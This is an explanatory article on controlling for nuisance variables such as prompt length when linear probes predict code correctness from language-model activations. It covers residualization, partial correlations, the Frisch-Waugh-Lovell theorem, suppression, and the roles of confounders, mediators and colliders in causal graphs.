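# Regressing out nuisance variables and the risk of removing the real signal

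## What does it mean to control for a variable in a model's activations?

Controlling for a variable means arranging a comparison so that the variable cannot produce the result. An epidemiologist who compares the health of smokers and non-smokers controls for age, because age differs between the groups and affects health on its own. Researchers face the same problem when they test whether a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, carry information about a property such as whether an answer is correct. A nuisance variable, such as the length of the text, may explain what they find, so they remove it from the activations first. When the nuisance variable is correlated with the property, removing it can also remove some of the information about the property.

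A small study from June 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty of controlling for a variable. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a language model's activations before it writes any code can predict whether its program will pass unit tests. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has about four billion parameters. It wrote a program for each of 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks, and unit tests sorted the programs into passes and failures.

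### Activations, probes and scores

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation (many papers say "hidden state"). Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and each of its activations has 2,560 dimensions. Di Cicco kept the activations at the last token of the prompt from the upper eight layers. At that point, the model has processed the whole problem but has not started generating the solution.

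A probe is a simple model that predicts a property, called the target property, from a network's activations. Here the target property is whether the first attempt passes its tests. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and add up the results to get a score. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. Researchers keep probes simple because, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a flexible probe can do well by memorising surface patterns in its training data, and its success is then evidence more about the probe than about the network.

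Probes are usually scored in one of three ways. Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on how common each label is. In Di Cicco's data, 266 of the 444 first attempts failed, so a rule that always predicts failure is right 60% of the time. The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) doesn't depend on these proportions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a passing program, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For numerical properties, such as a city's latitude, the usual score is R squared, the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for. R squared is 0 if the probe always predicts the average.

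Di Cicco trained the probe on 80% of the problems, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits, choosing the layer without using the test problems. The average AUC was 0.881. But a simple model given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, so length alone predicts success better than chance, and the probe might have been using it. Di Cicco therefore regressed each of the 2,560 activation dimensions on prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 0.842. Random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network predicted success from length no better than the simple model had (0.642 to 0.657). Di Cicco concludes that the activations carry "a correctness signal not reducible to input length", and treats the 0.039 drop as the small part of the original score that length could explain.

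### How a probe succeeds by way of something else

Training a probe means searching the activations for any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it is the pattern the researcher had in mind. A covariate is any measured variable, other than the target property, that varies across the inputs. If a covariate correlates with the target property in the training data, the probe can predict the label by detecting the covariate instead.

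A question's date, for example, can confound a probe for correctness. Many question sets mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model answers most of the older questions correctly and fails on the newer ones, so the probe can work by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a 784-question set to separate correctness from date, adding obscure older facts that were probably in a small model's training data but that it still gets wrong. Kazei also gave simple classifiers the question's wording, length, domain and expected difficulty, with no access to the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, the activations beat the best of these classifiers by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise.

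Researchers can test whether a benchmark leaked into a model's training data by training a probe to separate suspect items from clean ones. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that such a probe will use any difference between the two sets. If the clean items are simply newer, the probe can separate the two sets by topic and style alone.

A probe's raw score therefore needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) computes a floor for published probes by measuring how well the input text alone predicts the target. One well-known claim is that the language model Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. For places around the world, counts of two- to four-letter strings in the names predict the coordinates with an R squared of 0.61, and the published probes scored well above that. For places within New York City, the same kind of counts reach 0.33, while the published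 probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. The New York scores give no reason to think the probes found a map of the city rather than borough names in the input.

### What was the lost 0.039?

Di Cicco's drop has two possible explanations, and the regression can't distinguish them because it is identical in both cases. One of the contest sites behind the benchmark might have longer problem statements, and the model might happen to do worse on that site's problems for unrelated reasons. Length would then be an artefact of where the problems came from, and subtracting it would clean the result. Alternatively, harder problems might need longer statements because they have more conditions to set out. Activations that represent difficulty would then correlate with length, and subtracting length would remove some real information about difficulty.

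The second explanation is worth taking seriously because models' activations encode difficulty, so controlling for another variable could remove it. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict difficulty ratings based on human results. For problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ratings.

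A probe at the last prompt token may mostly detect problem difficulty. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) put a correctness probe there in the larger Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its AUC was 0.891 across all candidate programs for all problems, but 0.514 among candidates for the same problem, which is close to chance, as expected when every candidate shares the same prompt. So "correctness" before generation means something like "this is a problem the model tends to solve". If length tracks that, it is partly a sign of the target property and only partly a nuisance variable, meaning a covariate that the researcher has decided should not count. Deciding whether to treat length as signal or nuisance requires knowing why it correlates with correctness, which the regression does not show.

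The drop of 0.039 measures only what the new probe could not recover from everything else in the activations. It is not the amount of information that length contributed, since length alone beats chance by 0.157. Di Cicco's problems are labeled easy, medium or hard, and repeating the analysis within each tier would have been a first step toward distinguishing the interpretations, but the study does not report this.

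The answer matters little here, since 0.842 is still far above 0.657. The same ambiguity is more serious when a control removes half of a result. The opposite worry is that the control was too weak. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also predicted success on LiveCodeBench before generation, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe reached 0.91 and prompt length 0.64, close to Di Cicco's figures. A classifier that used only which words appear in the prompt reached 0.86. Prompt length is only a small part of the information in the prompt that predicts success, and removing it leaves the rest in place.

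### Three kinds of control

Di Cicco used residualization, which subtracts from a variable the part that a regression predicts from the covariate. The variable can be the activation itself or the probe's output. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, residualized the probe's scores against the length of each response and the average log-probability the model gave its tokens. A regression can include several covariates at once. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from features of a planning problem's formal description, then probed the remainder for the problem's difficulty. Residualization takes little compute and keeps every example, but it subtracts all the variation the covariate linearly predicts, whatever the reason for the correlation.

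Matched controls change the examples and leave the activations as they are. The researcher chooses or writes comparison examples that equal the test examples on the covariate, so the covariate can't explain any difference between them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, which holds the question's difficulty exactly constant. A whole dataset can also serve as a matched control. Braun's example is GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems whose makers matched it to the older benchmark GSM8K on the rate at which people solve the problems, the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answers. Matching controls only for the covariates the researcher thought to match, so the examples can still differ in other ways.

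Concept erasure edits the activations so that a class of probes, usually linear ones, can no longer predict a given concept. Roughly, it finds the directions in activation space along which the concept varies and removes the variation along them. Residualization needs the covariate's value for every new example, but a fitted erasure doesn't, so a researcher can apply it inside a running network and observe how the network's behaviour changes. If the target property varies along some of the same directions, the edit removes that part of its variation too.

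### Three questions for one control

Researchers often want a single controlled score to answer several questions at once. Three of these questions are worth separating, because evidence about one can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Controlling for a covariate can mean testing whether the activations contain information about the property beyond what the covariate provides. This takes two probes, one given only the covariate and the other given both the covariate and the activations. The second probe's gain over the first is what the activations add. Comparing two separate scores, such as 0.842 and 0.657, can miss this contribution. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with parts of speech. The word itself usually determines whether it is a noun or a verb. If the activations encoded the part of speech only in the ambiguous cases, a probe on them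 would score worse than a probe on the words. Subtracting the scores would suggest that the activations add nothing, even though they hold the information the words lack.

Kirin ran this kind of comparison on a 2.6-billion-parameter model solving logic puzzles, using activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Adding the activations to a baseline of the model's token probabilities raised the AUC by 0.153. When the baseline also included prompt length, proof depth and four other facts about the question, the gain fell to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Kirin rightly does not conclude from this what share of the signal is difficulty, since the fall shows only that the question features predict much of what the activations predict. A matched comparison between two answers to the same question was more informative, with the probe scoring the correct answer higher in 74% of 73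 pairs. A language model fine-tuned on the visible text did about as well, so the information was not found only in the activations.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. The probe is a separate model, trained without using the network's own task, and Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property did not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property from the activations. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes, for code reasoning, that a successful probe also does not establish that later layers can decode the same information.

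Part of a model's activation can also control its output while carrying little information about whether that output is right. Campos and colleagues searched for a small part of the activation that controls a model's yes-or-no verdict on a program. They found one in some layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where copying that part from one input to another transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time. But a probe trained on the same part could barely predict whether the verdict was right in programming languages absent from its training. Its AUC was 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with a random part of the same size. Removing prompt length from the activations doesn't show whether a part controls the verdict or predicts its correctness.

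A probe's score can hold up under every control on the list and still measure something other than the intended variable. Lu's rival explanation for correctness probes is that they may be detecting the model's own judgement, which usually agrees with the facts. Lu tested this by collecting correct answers that the model rejected when asked about them, and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu selected cases in which the model's verdict was confident, so they do not show how common such conflicts are. A direction fitted only to the difference between correct and incorrect answers ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in all eight tests that crossed between mathematics and film questions.

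Lu then fitted separate directions for correctness and for the model's verdict. The verdict direction carried over from one subject to the other in all four models, but the correctness direction did not. This pattern held when Lu matched the answers on length, and also when Lu regressed length and log-probability out of the scores.

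## How much signal goes when a covariate is regressed out?

Di Cicco removed prompt length with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. For one activation dimension x and a covariate Z, least squares finds the line a + bZ that predicts x with the smallest total squared error. The slope b is the covariance of x and Z divided by the variance of Z. Subtracting this line from x leaves the residual, which has zero correlation with Z in the data used for the fit.

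We can draw each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows equals their correlation, so uncorrelated variables are at right angles. Regressing x on Z drops a perpendicular from the tip of x onto the line through Z. The foot of the perpendicular marks the prediction, and the perpendicular is the residual. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, uses this picture in a blog post on concept erasure to show that the residual, shifted to keep x's original mean, is the closest variable to x that is uncorrelated with Z. Residualization therefore makes the smallest change to x that removes the correlation, but that change can still be large.

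### A worked example

Let S be the signal a researcher wants to find, such as the difficulty of a problem, and let Z be the length of the problem's statement. Both have variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.6. An activation dimension x equals S plus independent noise of variance 1, so it correlates with length only because difficulty does.

Before any removal, the variance of x is 1 + 1 = 2 and its covariance with S is 1. The correlation between x and S is therefore 1/√2, or 0.71.

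The covariance of x with Z is 0.6, so regressing x on Z gives a slope of 0.6 and a residual of x − 0.6Z. The residual's variance is 2 − 0.36 = 1.64, and its covariance with S is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The correlation with S falls to 0.64/√1.64, or 0.50.

Regressing Z out of S as well gives S − 0.6Z, which has a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Its covariance with the residual of x is also 0.64, so the correlation between the two residuals is 0.64/√(1.64 × 0.64), or 0.62.

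The residual of x is (S − 0.6Z) + noise, so the regression has removed 36% of the signal's variance and none of the noise. In general, it removes a share ρ² of the signal's variance. The table repeats the calculation for three values of ρ. The raw correlation between x and S is 0.71 in every row.

| Correlation of S and Z (ρ) | Signal variance left (1 − ρ²) | Correlation with S after residualizing x alone | Correlation after residualizing both |
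|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The loss depends on the square of the correlation, so regressing out a weakly correlated covariate removes little signal. Di Cicco's length baseline has an AUC of 0.657, which corresponds to a correlation of very roughly 0.27 between length and success if lengths are normally distributed with the same spread among passes and failures. Removing length would then leave about 93% of the variance in success, so a small drop was to be expected whether length was signal or nuisance.

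Psychologists describe the same loss in terms of reliability, the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, point out that residualization does not remove the random error, so error makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.50, residualizing one on the other lowers its reliability to 0.73. If they correlate at 0.75, it falls to 0.54. In the worked example, the signal's share of the variance in x falls from 50% to 39%.

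### Residualizing one variable or both

The 0.50 is a semipartial correlation, with Z removed from only one of the two variables. Its square, 0.25, is the share of the variance in S that x explains beyond what Z explains. The 0.62 is a partial correlation, with Z removed from both. Its square, 0.39, is the share that x explains of the variance in S that Z leaves unexplained (0.25 out of 0.64).

The semipartial correlation measures how much a probe would add to a prediction based on length. The partial correlation comes closer to measuring how well x tracks difficulty among problems of equal length.

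Probing studies often report something like the semipartial figure without naming it. Di Cicco residualized the activations but scored the new probe against the original pass/fail labels, which still contain the part of success that correlates with length. A residualized feature can't recover that part. In the worked example, even a perfect feature, with x equal to S, would correlate at only 0.8 with S after residualization. Some of the fall from 0.71 to 0.50 comes from this lower maximum.

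### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

Another way to control for Z is to leave x alone and give the regression both variables. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem relates the two approaches. Suppose that least squares predicts an outcome y from x and Z together:

y = a + bx + cZ + r

Here r is the error, which least squares makes uncorrelated with both x and Z. By the theorem, regressing Z out of both x and y, and then regressing the residual of y on the residual of x, gives exactly the same slope b.

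*Bayesian Topic Regression for Causal Inference* (2021) includes a short proof in matrix form. In words, the first step is to residualize every term of the equation on Z. The constant a and the term cZ vanish because a regression on Z fits both exactly. The error r stays the same because it is uncorrelated with Z. This leaves residual of y = b × (residual of x) + r. The residual of x is x minus a constant and a multiple of Z, so r is uncorrelated with it too. This condition defines a least-squares fit, so b must be the slope.

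Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, notes that statisticians have known the result since 1907 and that it follows from linear algebra alone, without assumptions about how the data arose. It therefore holds whether Z is a confounder, a consequence of x or correlated with x only by chance in this dataset.

For probing, the theorem means that a least-squares probe trained on residualized activations learns the same activation weights as one trained on the original activations with the covariate Z as an extra input. The residualized probe's predictions leave out Z's contribution, but its weights are no cleaner. For other probes, including the logistic regressions researchers often use for yes-or-no labels, the weights are only approximately equal.

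Under the theorem, the predictor must be residualized but the outcome need not be, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. Regressing the original y on the residual of x still gives the slope b, although the book warns that the standard errors will be wrong.

The reverse shortcut, which residualizes the outcome but not the predictor, gives the wrong slope. Robert Freckleton criticised this practice in ecology in 2002. In the worked example, the true slope of x on S is 1, but regressing the residual of x on the original S gives 0.64, which is the true slope multiplied by 1 − ρ². Residualizing S as well brings the estimate back to 1. Removing length from activations and then comparing the average activation for correct and incorrect answers is the same shortcut, and it understates the difference if correctness and length are correlated. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and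 mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* cites an older demonstration by Maxwell that comparing groups on residuals from one regression line fitted to the whole sample gives a significance test that is too conservative.

*Causation, not collinearity*, a paper on the evolution of brain size, warns that swapping predictor and response in a multiple regression changes the answer. In the worked example, predicting x from S and Z correctly gives Z a weight of zero, since x does not depend directly on length. Predicting S from x and Z gives Z a weight of 0.37, because x is a noisy measure of difficulty and length helps predict it. Like the second regression, a probe predicts the property from activations, so a large weight on length in a combined probe doesn't show that the activations depend on length.

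*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) applies the theorem to a transformer's activations. It predicts the activations jointly from the hidden variables behind the data, whereas a linear probe predicts a variable from the activations. Some of these variables correlate because the rules that generate the data link them, so if the activations follow one variable, a linear probe for a linked variable will also succeed. The joint regression can tell which of the two the activations follow, because it uses only the part of each variable that the others do not predict.

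### Shared variance belongs to neither variable

Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, used a small dataset on reading times to show what happens to the part of the signal that x and Z share. Ten people each read seven sentences. The predictors were the number of words in a sentence and the number of new arguments, roughly the people and things the sentence introduces. The two correlate at 0.70, since arguments require words. The table gives each predictor's estimated effect, in seconds of reading time per word or per new argument.

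| Analysis | Words | New arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Each predictor alone | 0.437 | 1.512 |
| Both, unaltered | 0.317 | 0.664 |
| Both, with words residualized | 0.317 | 1.512 |
| Both, with new arguments residualized | 0.437 | 0.664 |

Residualizing words leaves the estimate for words the same as in the model with both original predictors, as the theorem predicts. The estimate for new arguments changes, returning to the value it had when new arguments was the only predictor. The variance that both predictors could explain is now attributed to new arguments, only because the researcher chose to residualize words. The effect of new arguments also becomes statistically significant, which it was not with both predictors unaltered. All three two-predictor models explain the same proportion of the variance.

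Wurm and Fisicaro wrote their paper because psycholinguists were residualizing predictors in the belief that this would reveal a variable's "true" effect. They accept that the procedure suits a narrower question, such as whether people's ratings of how common a word is add anything to objective counts. An earlier study had tested this using the part of the ratings that the counts did not predict. Residualization also has defenders. *Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity* (2024) cites work that develops the method in full and sets out its advantages over ridge regression and principal components, two common alternatives for correlated predictors. But neither view gives a reason to think that the part the predictors share belongs to only one of them.

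Commonality analysis measures the shared part by comparing how much variance the predictors explain alone and together. In the worked example, x alone explains 50% of the variance in S, Z alone explains 36%, and together they explain 61%. So 25% is unique to x (61 − 36), 11% is unique to Z (61 − 50), and the remaining 25% is shared. Half of what x explains counts as shared with length, even though x was built only from difficulty and noise.

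It would be a mistake to conclude that the shared 25% must really belong to x. Let U stand for S − 0.6Z, the part of difficulty that is uncorrelated with length. The feature can then be written in either of two ways:

x = S + noise

x = 0.6Z + U + noise

The first equation describes a feature that tracks difficulty, while the second describes one that detects length and also tracks the part of difficulty unrelated to length. The equations are algebraically the same, so they imply the same correlations, and no regression on these variables can distinguish the two descriptions. An experiment that padded the problem statements without making the problems harder might distinguish them, because x would rise under the second description and stay the same under the first.

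*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that a regression coefficient is algebraically only a slope computed from residuals. The usual wording of regression results hides this, so people read the coefficient as the effect of one variable with other conditions held the same.

### When removing a covariate raises the correlation

Removing a covariate can also strengthen a relationship or reverse its sign, which statisticians call suppression. Lynam and colleagues describe a classic case from 1941, in which psychologists used a test of mechanical ability to predict how well people would perform as pilots. Candidates needed verbal skill to read the test's directions, so their scores partly reflected reading. Adding a verbal test to the regression removed this noise and strengthened the relationship between mechanical scores and pilot performance.

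To include suppression in the worked example, let x depend directly on length: x = S + cZ + noise. Regressing out Z removes cZ, along with 0.6Z from the signal. The residual is S − 0.6Z + noise for every value of c, so its correlation with S is always 0.50. The raw correlation depends on c and is 0.78 when c is 1, 0.71 when c is 0, and 0.30 when c is −1. In the last case, removing length raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.50 because the regression removes more interference than signal, though it still takes 36% of the signal's variance. A score can therefore improve under a control that also removes signal.

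Wurm and Fisicaro simulated 10,000 datasets of 100 items for each of five levels of correlation between two predictors. One predictor always correlated with the outcome at about 0.32 and the other at about 0.22. The weaker predictor's standardized coefficient was 0.22 when the predictors were uncorrelated, 0.12 when they correlated at 0.35, −0.05 at 0.75, and −0.86 at 0.95. The coefficient turns negative once the correlation between the predictors exceeds the weaker predictor's correlation with the outcome divided by the stronger one's, here about 0.69.

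These reversals come from putting two correlated predictors in one model, and happen with or without residualization. Wurm and Fisicaro describe researchers studying children's and adults' grammar who saw a coefficient change sign and blamed a quirk of residualization, but the ordinary two-predictor model would have given the same sign. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* describes a large regression weight paired with a small structure coefficient (the predictor's correlation with the regression's predictions) as a warning sign for suppression.

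Suppression also doesn't fit the common picture of explained variance as two overlapping circles. When the simulated predictors correlated at −0.50, their separate contributions added up to about 15% of the variance, but together they explained 29% (after the usual adjustment for sample size). In commonality analysis, the shared part is the difference, about −14%. An area can't be negative, so "shared variance" is better understood as a difference between the fits of several models than as information contained in both variables.

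Wurm and Fisicaro doubt that researchers often find correlations high enough to reverse a sign, unless they are using regression to choose between two nearly identical predictors. In the reading-time data, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 for this to happen.

### What the residual measures

Even when a residual is calculated correctly, it may be hard to interpret. Wurm and Fisicaro borrow an example from basketball, where taller players get more rebounds, but this relationship no longer holds when the analysis controls for weight. Height with weight regressed out is not the height of any actual player, and we can't tell from the result what would happen if height and weight were unrelated.

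Lynam and colleagues used questionnaires from 332 prisoners to test how much a residual can differ from the original variable. One scale measured proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and aimed at getting something, and the other measured reactive aggression, which is a response to provocation. The two scales correlated at 0.80, so residualizing one on the other removes 64% of its variance, and the residual correlates at only 0.60 with the original scale.

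They then compared how each scale related to 14 measures of personality and psychopathy, using an index on which 1 means an identical pattern. The two original scales had a similarity of 0.98, which fell to 0.02 after each was residualized on the other. The similarity between proactive aggression and its own residual was only 0.41. In the residual, the positive relationship with fearlessness disappeared, and the relationship with coldheartedness, which had not been statistically significant, became significant. It would be wrong to describe proactive aggression as both fearless and coldhearted, because the original scale is related to fearlessness and the residual to coldheartedness.

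Expertise does not help much in guessing what a residual will measure. *Perils of partialing* reports that clinical, social and personality psychologists did poorly overall when they estimated how residualized versions of familiar variables, such as anxiety and depression, would relate to personality traits.

Psychologists wrote these scales item by item, and their content is known. A researcher who regresses length out of 2,560 activation dimensions has much less information about what remains. Lynam and colleagues recommend always reporting the raw relationships next to the residualized ones and stating conclusions in terms of the residual. For Di Cicco's probe, the conclusion would be that the part of the activations not linearly predictable from prompt length predicts success with an AUC of 0.842.

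## When is a covariate a nuisance, and when is it part of the effect?

Regressing out length gives the same numbers whether length is an artefact of the problems' source or a consequence of their difficulty. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to say what causes what. Causal graphs let researchers write down such claims and work out from them what an adjustment will do.

### Causal graphs and the back-door criterion

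A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow from cause to effect. The arrows can't form a loop, and the graph must include every shared cause of any two of its variables. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) point out in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* that leaving out an arrow is a strong claim, because it means one variable has no direct effect on the other.

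Let T be the difficulty of a programming problem, and let Y be one feature of the activations that a model computes from the problem's statement. The total effect of T on Y is how much Y would change if someone made the problem one unit harder and let everything that depends on difficulty change too. The correlation between T and Y can differ from this effect because T and Y can also be associated through other paths in the graph. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A path from T to Y that begins with an arrow into T is called a back-door path, and it can make T and Y correlate even if T has no effect on Y.

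Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks the path, so the path no longer contributes to the association. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. A collider blocks the path until the researcher adjusts for it or for one of its effects.

The back-door criterion combines these rules. A set of covariates meets it if none of them is an effect of T and together they block every back-door path. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, calls this a sufficient condition for removing confounding bias, whether by regression, stratification or matching, which are equivalent in large samples.

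### Good and bad controls

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) applies the criterion to 17 small graphs to check whether, in each one, adding a covariate to a regression brings the estimate closer to the total effect.

The familiar nuisance covariate is a confounder, a common cause of T and Y. Suppose one contest site sets harder problems than another and has its own house style, which the activations encode. The site then affects both difficulty and the activations, and adjusting for the site removes the confounding bias. Adjusting for the house style would work equally well, because it lies on the same back-door path.

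A mediator lies on a path from T to Y. If harder problems need longer statements and the activations encode length, then difficulty (T) affects the activations (Y) partly through length. Adjusting for length blocks this part of the effect. If difficulty affects the activations only through length, the estimate falls to zero.

Adjusting for a descendant of a mediator (a variable that the mediator affects) also removes part of the effect. For example, harder problems might have more conditions, which affect the activations and also make the statement longer. Even if length itself has no effect on the activations, it is an imperfect measure of the number of conditions, so adjusting for it partly adjusts for them. Schisterman and colleagues calculate the loss when all the relationships are linear and difficulty acts only through the mediator. If length equals b times the mediator plus noise,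 and all the noise terms have variance 1, adjusting for length divides the estimated effect by 1 + b². The estimate is halved when b is 1 and falls to a fifth when b is 2.

Some consequences of T are harmless to adjust for. If length depends on difficulty but has no other connection to the activations, Cinelli and colleagues class it as neutral. A regression of Y on both T and length still gives the right effect, though perhaps less precisely. But regressing length out of the activations without including T still shrinks the estimate, as in the earlier worked example.

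Adjusting for a collider can create an association where there was none. Suppose hard problems and a tendency to hedge both lead to longer responses, and Y tracks hedging but is unrelated to difficulty. Among responses of the same length, those to harder problems will tend to contain less hedging, so Y will seem to detect easy problems. If T and Y are uncorrelated and each correlates with response length at 0.6, adjusting for length gives T a standardized coefficient of −0.56.

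The M-shaped graph shows that this can happen with a covariate that T does not affect. Suppose experienced authors set harder problems and write fuller statements, and a site's template adds standard text, which the activations encode. The author's experience and the template then both affect statement length, so adjusting for length links experience to the template, and therefore difficulty to the activations. If all four arrows have a standardized strength of 0.6, the false coefficient is −0.15, smaller than in the previous example because the association passes through more arrows. The graph is a counterexample to the common rule of adjusting for every variable that describes the subjects before treatment. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote Paul Rosenbaum's 2002 view that there is "little or no reason" to leave such a variable out.

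Adjusting for a covariate can also amplify an existing bias. Suppose a contest's division determines how hard a problem should be but does not appear in the prompt, so it can affect the activations only through difficulty. The problem's topic, which is unmeasured, affects both difficulty and the activations, and this biases the estimated effect of difficulty. Adjusting for the division makes the bias worse because it removes variation in difficulty that has nothing to do with topic, so topic accounts for a larger share of what is left. For linear relationships, Pearl shows that the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), where c is the standardized effect of the division on difficulty. The factor is about 1.6 when c is 0.6 and 5.3 when c is 0.9. In nonlinear models, the adjustment sometimes reduces the bias instead.

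Pearl concludes that researchers should choose covariates for their importance to the outcome rather than for how well they predict the treatment. But researchers can't tell from the data whether the division also affects the activations directly. Topic is unmeasured, so a graph with an added arrow from the division to the activations fits the data just as well as one without it.

### Overcontrol bias

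Overcontrol bias is the error that comes from adjusting for a mediator, or a descendant of one, when estimating a total effect. Epidemiologists usually call it overadjustment bias.

*The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (Rosenbaum, 1984) is an early analysis of the problem. In an observational study, adjusting for a variable measured after treatment can bias the estimate, but so can not adjusting, for different reasons. According to Rosenbaum, adjusting may be advisable if the later variable is a plausible substitute for an important earlier one that nobody measured. For example, test scores from the second year of high school might stand in for scores from before high school. Adjusting may also be advisable if the groups differ greatly on a later variable that the treatment should hardly have affected. In both cases, Rosenbaum recommends checking how far the conclusion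 depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

Schisterman and colleagues gave overadjustment a formal causal definition because researchers had used the word both for adjustments that add bias and for adjustments that only reduce precision. They illustrated it with about ten million American births. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die in their first four weeks. After adjustment for birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. Under a common rule of thumb, researchers keep a covariate if including it changes the estimate, which would favor adjusting for birth weight. But if smoking slows the growth of the fetus, and slow growth both lowers birth weight and raises the risk of death, the fall in the ratio is overcontrol bias. The data fit either confounding or overcontrol, and the small drop in Di Cicco's score is ambiguous in the same way.

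Controlling for a mediator exaggerates the total effect, or reverses its sign, when the path through the mediator works against the remaining paths. Many researchers expect such overcontrol to make effects look too small, and so treat a result that survives the control as conservative, if anything. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Not always towards the null*. In their simulation, education raises the risk of breast cancer by some routes and lowers it by reducing smoking. The total effect is 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking raises the estimate to 13 points.

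Length could do the same in a probing study. Suppose quality increases answer length, with a standardized effect of 0.6, and a feature of the activations rises with quality (0.3) but falls with length (−0.5). The total effect of quality on the feature is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is zero. The feature alone therefore can't be used to separate good answers from bad ones, but after adjustment for length it appears to rise with quality, with a coefficient of 0.3.

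Whether an adjustment is overcontrol depends on the question. The 0.3 would be correct as an estimate of the direct effect, which is the effect of quality that does not pass through length. Di Cicco's conclusion that the signal is "not reducible to input length" is closer to a claim about a direct effect, so removing length is more appropriate there than it would be for estimating everything the activations encode about correctness. Estimating a direct effect also requires assuming that no unmeasured variable, such as a site's template, affects both length and the activations. If one does, length is also a collider, and adjusting for it opens a new path.

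A variable's role also changes with the effect under study. If difficulty affects both length and the activations, and length also affects the activations, then difficulty is a confounder when a researcher estimates the effect of length on the activations, while length is a mediator when the researcher estimates the effect of difficulty. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhea in Kenya, recommends fitting a separate regression for each effect in this situation. Health researchers seldom state these roles. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* examined 84 reviews and found that only four had clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators.

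### Correlations cannot decide the role

We can't tell from correlations alone whether a covariate is a confounder or a mediator. For example, let T be difficulty, M the length of the statement, and Y a feature of the activations, each with variance 1. M affects Y with a strength of 0.5, T affects Y directly with a strength of 0.3, and an arrow of strength 0.6 connects T and M.

If T causes M, harder problems need longer statements. If M causes T, long statements make problems harder, because there is more to keep track of. The correlations are the same either way:

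T and M: 0.6

T and Y: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

M and Y: 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68

A third graph, in which both T and Y affect M, also produces these correlations when the coefficients are 0.6 from T to Y, 0.3 from T to M and 0.5 from Y to M. In this graph, M can't be prompt length, because the prompt exists before the activations, but it could be response length.

| What causes what | Role of M | True total effect of T on Y | Estimate without M | Estimate adjusting for M |
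|---|---|---|---|---|
| M affects T and Y | Confounder | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T affects M, and M affects Y | Mediator | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T and Y both affect M | Collider | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The adjusted estimate is (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.68)/(1 − 0.6²) = 0.3 for all three graphs, because the formula uses only the correlations. This estimate equals the total effect only if M is a confounder. More data would not help, since the example already assumes the correlations are known exactly.

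We also can't tell whether a covariate is a nuisance or part of the effect from how strongly it correlates with the exposure. *Collinearity and Causal Diagrams* examines covariates that correlate strongly with the exposure because they are mediators, confounders or colliders. With the right model for each case, estimates of the total effect remain unbiased even when the correlation is almost perfect.

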